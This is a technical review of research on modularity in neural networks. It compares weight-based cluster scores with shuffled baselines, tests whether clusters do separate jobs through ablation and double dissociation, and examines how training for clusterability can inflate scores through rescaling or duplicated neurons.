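### When absolute and relative clusterability disagree

A network's n-cut alone does not show whether, or by how much, the network does better than its shuffles. The table shows results from Filan and colleagues with 12 clusters. VGG and Inception are families of convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero.

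| Network | N-cut | Average of shuffles | Networks below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perceptron, L1, before pruning | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| MNIST perceptron, L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| Inception-V3 on ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 0 of 1 |

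Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut in the table, which Filan and colleagues think is likely due to its modular architecture. Its layers contain parallel branches, which shuffling within layers would leave in place, and its shuffles score almost as low as the network. VGG-16 is much less clusterable, but the gap between its n-cut and that of its shuffles is larger. It scored below all 100 of its shuffles, while one of Inception-V3's 100 shuffles scored as low as the network.

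L1 regularization improves absolute clusterability but worsens relative clusterability. Before pruning, it lowers the n-cut of MNIST perceptrons from 10.02 to 9.06, which makes them more clusterable in absolute terms. But random shuffles of the same weights score 6.50, so the networks are much less clusterable than their shuffled versions. The gap is wider after pruning, when the networks score 10.06 and the shuffles 2.72.

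The better measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to take a network apart cares how much weight crosses the cluster boundaries, whatever produced the clusters. Relative clusterability is more useful for studying what training did.

### Nearly disconnected groups

The very low scores of the L1 shuffles may not reflect good clusters. Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, explain how spectral clustering goes wrong on sparse graphs. A sparse random graph has many small groups of nodes connected to the rest by a single edge, and the number of these groups grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

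Suppose one of these groups has ten nodes, joined by nine edges that form no loops. One more edge leaves the group, so the degrees of its nodes add up to 19 and it contributes 1/19, or about 0.05, to the n-cut. Eleven such groups and one cluster containing everything else would have an n-cut of about 0.6. By this measure the graph is extremely clusterable, although nearly all of it is in one cluster.

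This probably happens when shuffling scatters the few strong weights of an L1 network randomly among many weak ones. If so, the gap between 10.06 and 2.72 mostly means that the shuffled copies break into fragments and the trained network does not. The shuffles of pruned VGG networks with L1 regularization score even lower, at 0.74.

Trained networks can have the same problem, which is why Filan and colleagues retrained some of their L2 networks. Retraining selects networks by the score being studied, with no cutoff more precise than "significantly above zero". The selection is also one-sided unless they redrew fragmented shuffles too, which they do not mention. Dropping only the low-scoring trained networks makes L2 networks look less clusterable, both absolutely and relative to their shuffles. This makes it hard to interpret the reported result that only three of five pruned L2 networks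 on MNIST were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

A better remedy would treat both sides alike. Zhang and Rohe study a method that adds a weak edge between every pair of nodes, with strength τ/*N*, where *N* is the number of nodes and τ is about the average degree. If τ is 20 and the graph is large, the ten-node group's contribution rises from 0.05 to about 0.92. For a cluster that contains half the nodes and has 20 percent of its edge weight on edges leaving the cluster, the contribution rises only from 0.20 to 0.35, so the algorithm now selects this cluster instead.

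They tested this on 37 real networks, adding the extra edges to find a division but scoring it on the original graph. The smaller part of the division typically grew from hundreds of nodes or fewer to thousands. When they held out half the edges, some of the groups found by the standard method had no internal edges in the held-out half. Adding the weak edges to a trained network and all its shuffles would make it unnecessary to discard any runs. Reporting cluster sizes would also let readers spot the fragments.

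### Networks trained on random images

A trained network might be more clustered than its shuffled versions because it learned something, or because many rounds of weight updates have this effect whatever the data. To distinguish these explanations, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images made of random pixels, each with a random label from 0 to 9. A network can learn nothing from these images except their individual labels.

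Perceptrons trained on 60,000 random images never got above chance accuracy. Before pruning, their n-cut averaged 10.29 without dropout, within the range for untrained networks. After pruning it was 9.34, compared with 9.33 for their shuffles, and none of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles. Neither dropout nor training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made a difference.

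Networks trained without dropout on only 3,000 random images memorized every label. Their n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles, and each of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Dropout made memorizing harder, reducing average accuracy to 21 percent. With dropout, six of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles.

This is fairly good evidence that fitting the data, rather than the updates alone, makes these perceptrons more clusterable than their shuffled versions. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fitting, because the memorizing networks also saw fewer images, many more times each, in a fixed order. But longer training doesn't explain the result, since the memorizing networks received only about a quarter as many updates as the networks that failed to learn in the main experiment.

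The evidence is weaker for a strict rule that networks become relatively clusterable if and only if they learn. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, with 4 clusters, four of the twenty networks trained for 1,000 passes beat all 320 of their shuffles while still guessing at random. Almost none would be expected to do so by chance. Conversely, ten perceptrons in the same paper, trained without dropout on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, reached 65 percent accuracy on the training images, but after pruning only one beat all its shuffles, and five scored worse than all of theirs. Small convolutional networks reach 99 percent accuracy on MNIST, but Filan and colleagues found that none of them beat all its shuffles after pruning.

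The memorization result also weakens the case that clusters correspond to parts of a task. Random labels have no natural subtasks, yet the networks that memorized them had an n-cut of 8.75, between those of networks that learned real digits (8.88) and real clothing (8.69). This degree of clustering therefore doesn't require a task with meaningful parts.

Filan and colleagues tried to test the effect of task structure more directly by squeezing two images side by side into one. In one version, both images show the same class, so either half is enough to answer. In the other, the network must give the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers, which should reward processing the halves separately. For pruned MNIST networks, the gap to the shuffles was 0.72 in the addition task and 0.11 in the same-class task. With clothing images, the gap was 0.41 for addition and 0.35 for same-class, but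 the addition networks also had the higher n-cut, so the two measures again give opposite results.

A second attempt mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions handled separate kinds of image, the mixture should have given a lower n-cut than either dataset alone. Without dropout, the n-cuts were 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines and 7.96 for the mixture.

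### Transformers and language models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have repeated the weight-shuffle test on a transformer, so the evidence for the main result comes from image classifiers, most of them small. Golechha and colleagues compared Pythia-70m with a fixed baseline, not with shuffled weights.

The closest work is *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), which scores connections between attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The score uses only the weights and measures how well the directions one head writes to in the residual stream align with the directions a later head reads from. The baseline randomly rotates one of the two heads, which keeps its weights as uneven as before but points them in random directions.

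In an untrained network with GPT-2's architecture, about 2 percent of head pairs are more than two standard deviations above this baseline, and 2 percent are more than two below. In the trained GPT-2, the shares for one of the three kinds of connection are 55 percent above and 34 percent below. Training clearly changes how heads connect. But nearly half of all connections are significantly above the baseline, so exceeding it isn't enough to identify special ones. Wang therefore chooses the edges of the graph by comparing each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind.

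The Louvain method then divides this graph into five communities with a Q of 0.283. Wang does not compare this Q with that of a random graph, but a random graph this sparse could have a similar Q. The graph has 133 connected heads and 717 links, or about 11 links per head. For a random graph with that many links per head, the rule from McDiarmid and Skerman, which leaves out a constant factor, gives a Q of one over the square root of 11, or about 0.3. Ablating one of the communities provides better evidence for them, because it sharply reduces the model's ability to copy from its context.

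Other recent studies use random baselines to answer different questions. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, link neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that influence the same predictions more often than expected from how often each is influential overall. This avoids linking neurons merely because each is often influential, but it does not test whether the whole graph is more clusterable than chance. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) compares the modularity of selected groups of neurons in language models with that of 100 random groups of the same size. This can show whether a group is unusual within its network, but not whether the network itself is unusually modular.

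*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles labels instead of weights. It measures how much the neurons for different tasks overlap, then randomly reassigns the tasks to cognitive domains 10,000 times to test whether tasks in the same domain share more neurons than randomly grouped tasks do. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads, by how the small model Pythia-14M responds to them. It then tests the clusters on graphs built from larger models, where they are still much more cohesive than random sets of tokens. Because the larger models weren't used to find the clusters, this comparison avoids the false positives that come from finding and testing clusters on the same graph.

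## Testing whether clusters of neurons do separate jobs

Comparing a network with shuffled copies can show that training arranged its weights into clusters, but not that the clusters do separate jobs. One reason to doubt that they do is that the networks that memorized random labels were about as clustered as those that learned real digits. The direct test is to damage a cluster and see which tasks the network gets worse at.

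### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists' standard of proof that two brain regions do separate jobs is double dissociation. Damage to one region must impair one function and spare another, and damage to the second region must do the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies this standard to artificial networks.

Showing that two clusters do separate jobs requires ablations with opposite effects. If ablating one cluster ruins multiplication and spares addition, multiplication may be the more fragile task, and ablating any other cluster might have the same effect. Fragility can't explain both results if ablating a second cluster ruins addition and spares multiplication.

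Saha and colleagues measure the strength of a double dissociation with an index:

DDI = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the drops in accuracy on the task each ablation should impair, and *c₁* and *c₂* are the drops on the task it should spare. In one of their experiments, a network receives noisy signals about motion and colour, along with a cue for which of the two to report. The intact network is right 87.2 percent of the time on both tasks. Removing the part identified with motion reduces accuracy to 50.8 percent on motion and 83.6 percent on colour. Removing the colour part reduces accuracy to 55.8 percent on colour and 84.6 percent on motion. The smaller intended drop is 0.314 and the larger side effect is 0.036, so the index is about 0.28. The index could not approach 1 here, because guessing is right half the time. A network reduced to guessing on the damaged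 task, with no side effects, would score about 0.37.

The same experiment shows why selectivity, or correlation with a task, falls short of this standard. Saha and colleagues used regression to find one direction in the network's activity that tracked the motion signal and another that tracked the colour signal. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variance in its signal. But erasing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network was not relying on it. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, borrow two neuroscientists' comparison to a picture of a car's speedometer, which shows the car's speed but reveals little about what makes the car move.

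Béna and Goodman cite work showing that ablation experiments with one lesion at a time can mislead, even when they produce a double dissociation.

### Ablating clusters in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues ablated clusters of neurons in image classifiers ranging from small MNIST perceptrons to ImageNet networks. They found the clusters by applying spectral clustering to the networks' weight graphs and correlation graphs, over the whole network or one layer at a time. When a cluster spanned several layers, they treated its neurons in each layer as a separate group. They ablated each group by setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero, then did the same to 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer for comparison.

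They reason that in an ideally modular network, each sub-task would be necessary, and one group of neurons would perform it and nothing else. This suggests two proxies for modularity. A group is important if ablating it causes a large drop in overall accuracy, and coherent if its neurons work on the same thing. One measure of coherence is the class range, the drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class minus the drop on the least-affected class. A group that only recognized trucks would have a large class range.

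Each group gets a percentile *p* based on its rank among 20 groups (itself and its 19 random counterparts). The percentile is 0.025 if the group scores higher than all the random ones, 0.075 if it scores higher than all but one, and so on up to 0.975. The Fisher statistic of a network is the average of −ln *p* over its groups. Its expected value by chance is 0.98 (it would be 1 if percentiles could take any value between 0 and 1). The logarithm makes the statistic sensitive to top-ranked groups, which contribute 3.69 each, compared with 0.03 for bottom-ranked groups.

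The second summary, the effect measure, is the average over groups of

2x / (x + μ)

where *x* is the group's score and μ is the average score of its random counterparts. A group that does as much damage as an average random group gets 1, and a group that does no damage gets 0.

These two summaries can disagree. Suppose that half of a network's groups do twice the average damage and rank first, while the other half do none and rank last. The Fisher statistic is then 1.86, far above chance, but the effect measure is only 0.67. Similarly, the importance of weight clusters in the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a Fisher statistic of 1.50 and an effect measure of 0.68. Some clusters were unusually important, but the typical one mattered less than a random group.

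The table shows the results for clusters found in the weight graph of the whole network.

| Network | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
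| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

Five kinds of network and four ways of clustering gave 20 conditions. The Fisher statistic for importance was significantly above chance in 19 of them, but the effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five of them. For class range, the Fisher statistic was significant in just two conditions, both with the CIFAR-10 networks, and the effect measure never exceeded 1. In VGG-16, ablating a cluster harmed the classes more evenly than ablating a random group.

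Hod and colleagues count a high Fisher statistic as a positive result even when the effect measure is low, because they want to screen networks for groups of neurons worth studying. This is reasonable for screening, but such a result is much weaker evidence that a network's clusters are its functional parts.

However, the effect measure runs slightly too low. A group that does three times the average damage scores 1.5 and a group that does none scores 0, so the two average 0.75 even though their mean damage is 1.5 times the average. Random groups would therefore average somewhat less than 1, so the ResNet-18 values, between 0.93 and 0.98, are not good evidence that its clusters matter less than random groups.

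Clusters could also be important merely because they group duplicate neurons. Ablating a cluster that contains every copy of some detector removes the detector entirely, while ablating a random group leaves some copies. Hod and colleagues found that clusters based on correlations, which are more likely to group duplicates, were not reliably more important than clusters based on weights. They also tested VGG networks trained without dropout or L2 regularization, which should contain fewer duplicates, and the Fisher statistics for importance were still above 0.98 in three of four conditions. So duplicates are probably not the whole explanation, though they could be a large part of it. The random groups also don't match the clusters in total weight, so ablating a cluster might do more damage simply because its neurons are more strongly connected.

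Clusters that don't specialize by class could still specialize in something else, such as edges and textures that many classes may need. To test this, Hod and colleagues used optimization to create, for each cluster and each random group, an image that excited its neurons as strongly as possible. A single image should excite a group more if the group's neurons detect related things. The images excited clusters significantly more than random groups in 15 of 20 conditions, but in none of the four with small convolutional networks.

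They also give an example with known sub-tasks, in which a perceptron has to add two digits shown side by side. Almost all clusters in its first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, far more than random groups of neurons did. Both results are evidence of selectivity because they show what the neurons respond to, not what the network loses without them.

### Networks built from two modules

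Testing for separate jobs in an image classifier is hard when nobody knows what the jobs are. Béna and Goodman avoided this problem by designing both the modules and the task. Their networks are recurrent, meaning neurons pass activations to one another over a series of time steps. Each network has two modules of 25 neurons, and each module receives an image of a different digit. The network must report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore read its own digit and send the other module just one bit.

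All neurons within a module are connected, and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between modules exist. The share of connections inside modules is 1/(1 + p), and the share expected at random is one half, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

This ranges from 0, when everything is connected, to 0.5, when the modules are completely separate. Béna and Goodman varied *p*, trained the networks, and measured specialization in three ways:

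- They trained a separate network to identify each digit from one module's activations.
- They trained a network to identify the digits from both modules' activations, then removed one module's activations and measured how much worse it did.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how strongly a module's activations correlated across these inputs.

All three measures gave similar results. Specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum.

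A Q of 0.4 sounds very modular, but it leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, for a message that needs one bit. With a single connection each way, Q is 0.498. The entire range from 69 connections to one fits between 0.4 and 0.5, which makes Q a poor guide to how much the modules can communicate. Ordinary networks are also much less modular than this. At a Q of 0.4, only 10 percent of connections run between modules, whereas about 70 percent of the edge weight crosses cluster boundaries in the pruned MNIST perceptrons trained with dropout. (The perceptrons were divided into 12 clusters, so the comparison is rough.)

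The formula for Q also counts connections without regard to their strength. Training could therefore make the few connections between modules very strong without changing Q.

These experiments show that a structurally separate module can contain information about the other module's digit, but not that it needs this information. Even the second measure removes activations from the input of a newly trained network, instead of disabling a module while the original network does its task. The results are strong evidence against assuming that information stays within one module, but less direct evidence about what would happen if a module were damaged.

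Specialization was also stronger when the modules had few neurons or very few connections between them, and weaker when the two digits were often the same. Giving both modules both images reduced specialization substantially. Module size then mattered most, because modules specialized when they were too small to identify both digits on their own.

Specialization also changed over time. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. It fell no further if the images were fixed, but kept falling if they contained fresh noise at every step. A measurement of a module's specialization can therefore depend on when the researcher takes it.

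### Looking for functions among the weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for functions among a network's weights rather than its neurons. They argue that clustering neurons may miss how functions are divided, because two functions can use different weights while passing through the same neurons, which are then little more than "wires".

Researchers train a network as usual, freeze its weights, and choose one task. They then train a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Every weight starts with a 90 percent probability of being kept, and training adjusts these probabilities to improve performance on the chosen task while a penalty pushes them down. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. The mask only keeps or removes weights because scaling them could give the network a function it did not have before.

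Inverting the mask removes exactly the weights needed for the task. In one experiment, a network receives four numbers and adds the first pair and the second pair separately, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Csordás and colleagues tested a feedforward network, in which signals only move forward through the layers, and an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
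|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those needed for first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those needed for second sum | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those needed for first sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those needed for second sum | 99% | 2% |

This is close to a perfect double dissociation in the LSTM, since guessing would be right 1 percent of the time. The feedforward network still gets about a fifth of the answers right on the damaged sum, perhaps because some of the remaining weights also help compute it. The inverted masks are better evidence than the original ones, because training a mask is a search for weights that can do a task, and the weights left after inversion did not come from such a search.

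The network had learned addition separately for each sum, although both require the same operation. In another experiment, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, and they shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Independent parts can therefore add to the work of understanding a network, because it may contain several versions of the same mechanism.

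Addition and multiplication separated less cleanly. With only the weights for one operation, the feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined. Multiplication also used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which partly explains the low overlap between the two sets of weights.

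In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found sets of weights whose removal sharply reduced accuracy on a single class. This is compatible with Hod and colleagues finding almost no class specialization in clusters of neurons, because weights that serve different classes can connect to the same neurons. Csordás and colleagues also searched for weights that matter to a particular class, whereas spectral clustering doesn't use classes.

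### Paths between modules

The two-module networks suggest one reason why modules with few connections between them can still depend on each other. A signal that crosses a single connection reaches one neuron, but at the next time step that neuron can pass it to every other neuron in its module. Q counts only direct connections, so it does not measure this spread.

Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, argue that structural modularity produces functional modularity only if paths of several steps also respect the boundaries between modules. They measure these paths with

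R = Σₖ (αW/λ)ᵏ

where *W* contains all of a recurrent network's weights, with their signs. The *k*-th power of *W* multiplies the weights along each path of *k* steps and adds up the results for every pair of neurons. Dividing by λ, the largest eigenvalue of *W*, keeps the sum under control, and α (set to 0.8) makes longer paths count less. The sum includes only paths short enough for a signal to complete while the network is running.

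In the simplest experiment, a network has 16 inputs in four groups and must average the noisy inputs within each group over five time steps. In the ideal solution, each output depends only on inputs from its own group. The part of R that links inputs to outputs correlated with this ideal pattern at 0.989, while the weights between hidden neurons correlated at only 0.238. When the task involved multiplying group averages, the correlations were 0.921 and 0.031.

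These figures probably exaggerate the difference between paths and weights. Hidden neurons, unlike inputs and outputs, have no fixed order. If they formed four perfect modules in a jumbled order, their weights would still correlate poorly with the ideal pattern, and Sharma and colleagues describe no step that sorts them. The high correlations for R are also less surprising than they look, because R estimates how each output depends on each input, and this dependence must be correct in any network that solves the task, however the network is organized inside.

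A more informative test would compare R across networks with different levels of structural modularity. Sharma and colleagues suggest this test but have not run it.

Paths can also respect boundaries that no individual neuron respects. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and no ReLU:

h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2

y1 = (h1 + h2)/2, y2 = (h1 − h2)/2

Output y1 always equals x1, and y2 always equals x2. The two paths from x2 to y1 have strengths of +½ and −½, so they cancel. But a weight graph uses absolute values, which hides the cancellation. The graph has every possible connection between neighbouring layers, and splitting the network into {x1, h1, y1} and {x2, h2, y2} gives a Q of 0. Ablating either hidden neuron also ruins both outputs. By these tests on neurons, the network has no modules, although it performs two separate functions.

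### Separate functions in shared neurons

Looking at directions in the hidden activity, instead of at individual neurons, reveals the two functions. The pair (h1, h2) equals x1 times (1, 1) plus x2 times (1, −1). Erasing the component along (1, 1) sets y1 to zero and leaves y2 unchanged, while erasing the component along (1, −1) sets y2 to zero and leaves y1 unchanged. Rotating the neuron axes by 45 degrees therefore reveals a perfect double dissociation.

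Saha and colleagues looked for such directions in trained networks. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B and one for everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. A rotation can mix neurons but preserves all lengths and angles. An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew, within limits. They train the matrix together with two simple readouts, one that must give the right answers for task A from the first block and one that must do the same for task B from the second.

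They then test the matrix by ablation. At every time step, they apply the matrix, set one block to zero, convert the result back into neuron activations and let the network continue running. They measure accuracy from the network's own outputs.

Saha and colleagues applied this to recurrent networks with 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. One task requires a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers chose this pair because they share no computational requirements. They trained networks with two different activation functions: softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

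| How the blocks are chosen | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons, by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions, after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Ablating neurons is enough to show a double dissociation in the softplus network but not in the tanh network, where trying to find a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. Yet 30 percent of the tanh network's neurons looked specialized, because their activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. Ablating them harmed the other task too much to produce a dissociation, so again selectivity did not predict the effect of damage.

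The index of 0.47 is high for this task. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the right direction, so random responses would be correct 20 percent of the time. If damage reduced the network to random responses on the task, the index could be at most about 0.8.

The amount of mixing needed varies between networks. In the networks that report motion or colour, which also use tanh, rotations gave an index near zero, and only the more flexible linear maps revealed a dissociation. Even with these maps, ablating the third block, which holds everything not assigned to either task, lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 percent, so the two functions still depend partly on something they share.

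Correlations between neurons' activity provide weaker evidence that functions can separate without visible modules. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) divided a recurrent network's neurons into two halves and penalized the network during training for mutual information between them, which is how much one half's activity reveals about the other's. In a network trained to separate two mixed signals without L2 regularization, Q was 0.380 for the correlations but only 0.013 for the weights. Adding L2 regularization raised the Q of the weights to 0.088. On a two-bit memory task, modules appeared earlier in training in the correlations than in the weights, among runs where both developed clear modules.

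A network can also lower the penalty without dividing the task between its two halves. In half of the 20 runs on the memory task, the weights did not form clear modules. Tomoda and colleagues show one such run in which one half of the neurons handled both bits. Training had largely disconnected the other half, which produced mostly noise and so shared little information with the first.

### Could a flexible map find separation anywhere?

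A linear map on 256 neurons has more than 65,000 adjustable numbers, so it might produce a dissociation in any network. The procedure also favours maps that dissociate, because Saha and colleagues repeatedly compute an approximate measure of selective damage during training and keep the version of the map that scores best.

Testing on held-out trials addresses part of this worry. They measured accuracy on 500 new trials per task, so it can't come from memorizing the trials used to fit the map. They also used the network's own outputs, so the readouts trained with the map can't explain the result. But held-out trials alone don't show that the separation existed before the map was fitted.

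Saha and colleagues therefore ran several controls. In ten networks trained to report motion or colour, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers averaged 0.010. No random or shuffled map matched the index of the fitted map for the same network.

These controls rule out stretching alone as the cause of a dissociation. But they are fairly weak, because a random map is unlikely to align with the relevant directions, and shuffling the answers removes the pattern that training could learn.

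Task pairs that share a computation are a harder test. In one pair, the network compares two stimuli shown either together or separated by a delay. In another, it makes the same comparison with or without a distracting signal that it must ignore. The map has the same freedom as before, but now learns from real tasks. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

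The method did not dissociate the overlapping tasks. This is also evidence that the dissociations it did find don't come from a map just erasing the input that specifies which task to perform. The overlapping tasks have separate instructions too, so erasing those could have dissociated them as well.

The controls are good evidence that the maps reveal a separation already present in these recurrent networks, but they don't establish the same for large models. Saha and colleagues also applied their method to vision models and to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but they tested those blocks by retrieval, checking whether inputs with similar activations in one block shared, for example, their artistic style. With a linear map, the style block of the vision model Swin-Base found images in the same style 16 times as often as the content block did. With permutations in place of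 a linear map, the ratio was 1.1. When they shuffled the labels used for training, the separation disappeared. These results are good evidence of selectivity, but by their own standard a double dissociation would require ablation.

The method also requires researchers to specify in advance which functions to look for, while spectral clustering requires only the weights. A researcher who doesn't yet know what a network computes therefore can't use the method to list the network's functions.

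### How well structure predicts function

Structural modularity is at best a weak predictor of functional independence in networks with ordinary training. Clusters found from the weights are important more often than expected by chance, so they are worth examining, but they are not necessarily independent. Structural modularity predicts independence better when the separation between clusters is extreme or when training encourages separation, as in the grid-world networks with a strong penalty on long connections.

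Inferring a lack of separate functions from a lack of clusters is even less reliable. The two-neuron example shows that this inference can fail completely, and the tanh networks show that ablating neurons can miss a separation that ablating directions reveals. A poor n-cut or Q therefore suggests that a network will be hard to take apart neuron by neuron, but it gives little reason to conclude that the network's functions are entangled.

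None of these studies measured n-cut or Q across many ordinarily trained networks and then tested each for a double dissociation. That experiment would show how strongly a better cluster score predicts that clusters do separate jobs. It would need tasks with known parts, such as the two-digit and two-sum tasks.

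## Training a network to score well on clusterability

Networks trained in the ordinary way are not very modular, so some researchers have tried to train them to form clusters. This usually improved the cluster scores with little loss of accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the networks became easier to break into separate parts, because a cluster score can improve without any change in what the network computes.

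### Rescaling neurons

A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number *c* multiplies its output by *c*. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by *c*, its activation becomes *c* times as large on every input. If we also divide its outgoing weights by *c*, the next layer receives the same input as before.

In the six-neuron network, the connections from inputs to hidden neurons have weight 2 and all lie inside clusters. The connections from hidden neurons to outputs have weight 1, and half of them cross between clusters. Rescaling both hidden neurons with *c* = 10 turns the 2s into 20s and the 1s into 0.1s. Each cluster's volume rises from 8 to 40.4, while the weight crossing between clusters falls from 2 to 0.2. The n-cut falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, and Q rises from 0.25 to about 0.495, just short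 of the maximum of 0.5 for two clusters. For any *c*,

n-cut = 1 / (c² + 1)

so networks that compute exactly the same function can have any n-cut between 0 and 1. Setting a hidden neuron's activation to zero also does the same damage in all of them, so they don't differ in functional independence either. Rescaling just moves edge weight from a layer that clusters badly to a layer that clusters well.

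Comparing the network with shuffled copies partly accounts for this rescaling. If every neuron in a layer is rescaled by the same *c*, the shuffled copies contain the same enlarged and shrunken weights, so their n-cuts change too. The comparison is less reliable if *c* differs between neurons, because shuffling scatters the large weights that rescaling concentrated on particular neurons.

### Fixing the length of the incoming weights

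Filan and colleagues expected that training for clusterability would lead to this kind of rescaling, which they say does not really make a network more modular. So after each weight update, they went through the hidden layers in order and rescaled each neuron. They computed *x*, the square root of the sum of the squares of the neuron's incoming weights and bias, then multiplied the incoming weights and bias by √2/*x* and the outgoing weights by *x*/√2. This leaves the network's function unchanged but removes the free choice of *c*. They chose √2 because it fits a standard way of initializing ReLU networks.

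In the six-neuron network, this step gives every connection a weight of √2, whether or not someone rescaled the network first. The n-cut is then 0.67, so even the original 0.5 depended on an arbitrary choice of scale. Filan and colleagues describe the step only for training with their clusterability penalty, so the n-cuts of their other perceptrons probably depend partly on the scale each neuron ended up with.

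Even with the fix, a network with spare neurons can lower its n-cut by using them to duplicate other neurons. Suppose the six-neuron network has *n* copies of each hidden neuron, each with an incoming weight of √2 and outgoing weights of √2/*n*. The function is the same and every incoming length is still √2, but the n-cut is now 2/(*n* + 2).

| Version of the six-neuron network | N-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|
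| Original | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rescaled with *c* = 10 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| Incoming length fixed at √2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Fixed length, ten copies of each hidden neuron | 0.17 | 0.42 |

A network can also raise its clusterability score by isolating useless nodes. Suppose one hidden neuron takes input only from a corner pixel that is black in every image, and passes its activation only to a second neuron with no outgoing connections. These three nodes contribute nothing to the output, but they form a perfect cluster because no edges connect them to the rest of the network. Both hidden neurons can still have incoming weight vectors of the required length.

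### Penalizing eigenvalues

N-cut is awkward to optimize with gradients because the assignment of neurons to clusters changes in jumps. Filan and colleagues instead penalize the small eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which are zero when the graph is in disconnected pieces. Cheeger inequalities imply that if the *k*-th smallest eigenvalue is near zero, the graph is close to splitting into *k* pieces.

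Eigenvalues have a convenient gradient. The normalized Laplacian has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix *S* = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2). If *u* is the eigenvector of *S* for the eigenvalue λ, scaled to length 1, and no other eigenvector shares that eigenvalue, then

∂λ/∂Sᵢⱼ = uᵢuⱼ

The rest of the calculation traces how each weight affects *S*. Rescaling would lower the penalty if nothing prevented it. With *c* = 10, rescaling reduces the second eigenvalue of the six-neuron network from 0.29 to about 0.005.

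Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They chose small networks because computing eigenvalues was slow, though they later traced most of the slowness to a coding problem. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and, as usual, measured n-cut with 12 clusters. Each row of the table is an average over ten networks.

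| Penalty | Pruned | N-cut | Average of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

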